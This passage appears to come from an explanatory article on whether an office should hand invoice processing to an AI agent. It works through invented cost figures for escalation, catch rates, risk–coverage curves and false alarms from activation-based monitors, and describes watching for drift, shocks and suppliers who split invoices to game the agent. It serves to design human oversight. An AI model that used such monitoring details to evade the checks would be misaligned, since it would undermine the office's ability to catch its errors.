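These results come from an agent that succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so they may not apply to a more reliable one. Customers of closed models usually can't see the activations. When failures are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 2% of runs fail, and a monitor flags half of those and 10% of the good runs. In 1,000 runs, it raises 108 alarms, of which only ten are for real failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such scores to decide which runs people should review first. A large distance also doesn't prove that a case is novel, since a familiar case can fail in an unusual way.

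### Whether to hand the task over

Once the office has a novelty rate and a catch rate, it can estimate whether delegation will save money. The amounts in this example are relative to having a person do the work from the start. The agent saves $4 on each ordinary invoice. It escalates 80% of novel invoices, which cost $15 each because an employee has to work out what has already happened. It mishandles the other 20% without flagging them, at a cost of $400 each. A novel invoice therefore costs 0.8 × $15 + 0.2 × $400 = $92 on average.

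If *q* is the novelty rate, the average gain per invoice is $4 × (1 − *q*) − $92 × *q*. At 1.2%, this is about $2.85. The gain reaches zero when *q* is 4/96, or about 4.2%, so the office could be wrong about its novelty rate by a factor of three and still not lose money. It has much less room for error on the catch rate:

| Novel invoices caught | Average cost of a novel invoice | Gain per invoice at 1.2% novelty | Break-even novelty rate |
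|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $34.25 | $3.54 | 10.5% |
| 80% | $92.00 | $2.85 | 4.2% |
| 50% | $207.50 | $1.46 | 1.9% |
| 20% | $323.00 | $0.08 | 1.2% |
| 0% | $400.00 | −$0.85 | 1.0% |

Uncertainty about the catch rate compounds uncertainty about the novelty rate. At a novelty rate of 2.2%, the top of the office's interval, the office still gains $1.89 per invoice if the agent catches 80% of novel invoices, but loses $0.65 if it catches 50%. A trial with only 12 novel invoices could hardly distinguish those catch rates, so the office would learn more from a longer trial than from labelling another thousand old invoices.

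The $4 must be net of the cost of failures on familiar invoices. In the invented trial, the agent silently got 20 familiar invoices wrong. At $400 each, those failures would cost $8,000, or $1.62 for each of the 4,940 familiar invoices. The $92 also assumes that the agent never gets a novel invoice right alone. In the trial it got half of them right but escalated only 18 of the other 30, which makes the figure $82.50 per novel invoice.

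The $400 is the least certain of these numbers. Suppose most uncaught errors cost $100, but one in 100 costs $30,000. The average is about $400, but an office that had seen 12 such errors would have an 89% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones, in which case it would estimate the average at $100. It would do better to estimate the cost of the worst plausible error and cap it, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment above a certain amount.

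The table also leaves out false alarms. When the agent escalates an ordinary invoice to an employee, the office loses the $4 saving and pays $15, a difference of $19. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% saves about 69 cents per invoice, so it pays off only if the agent escalates less than about an additional 3.7% of ordinary invoices.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule for a single case is that the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error). Compared with a correct answer, an escalation costs the office $19 and an uncaught error costs $404, so the threshold is 1 − 19/404, or 95.3%. The rule works only if the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent that overestimates its chances by ten points would act on some invoices it has only an 86% chance of getting right.

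The office can avoid relying on these estimates by using the risk–coverage curve from its trial. In this invented curve, the agent would get 1.2% of invoices wrong if it never escalated:

| Coverage | Selective risk | Gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | −$0.85 |
| 98% | 0.3% | $2.43 |
| 95% | 0.1% | $2.67 |
| 90% | 0.05% | $1.92 |

The best of these is 95%. Lowering it to 90% would catch one more error in every 2,000 invoices, but employees would have to handle 100 more escalations to find it.

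### What the estimate misses

The interval around the novelty rate assumes that each case is a separate random draw, so it doesn't account for a shock that hits many cases at once, as the San Francisco blackout did to Waymo's cars. The office can detect such shocks by counting escalations per day and by reason. If it receives 200 invoices a day, about 2.4 will be novel. If novel cases were independent, ten or more would arrive on about one day in 5,000, so an alarm set at ten would nearly always point to a common cause. Someone also needs the authority to pause the agent, and enough staff need to know the work to take over for a day or two. The agent won't escalate a new kind of case if it doesn't notice that the case is new, so the office should also watch figures that don't depend on the agent, such as total payments and complaints from suppliers.

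Drift slowly makes the estimate out of date. To detect changes in the work, the office can label a fresh random sample of invoices every month, including those the agent completed without escalating, and check how many fall outside the current list. It also needs to rerun a fixed set of old invoices with known answers after every update to detect changes in the agent. Some model updates happen without the office doing anything, so it should run this set on a schedule too. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation whenever the model, its instructions, its permissions or its sources of knowledge change.

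Automation can also create new kinds of cases, which won't appear in any sample taken before it was introduced. Suppliers may discover that the agent pays any invoice under $500 without questions and split their invoices to stay below that amount. Some may start using their own agents to write invoices and answer queries. The text monitor's score fell when a different model played the customer, which shows how much a change in the other party can matter.

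A shadow trial won't reveal this either, because suppliers can't react to an agent that isn't acting yet. The office could introduce the agent for a random half of its suppliers and compare how many new kinds of invoice arrive from each half over the next few months. It has to randomize by supplier because, if it assigned each invoice at random, a supplier who had learned to split invoices would send split ones to both the agent and the staff, and the comparison would show no difference.
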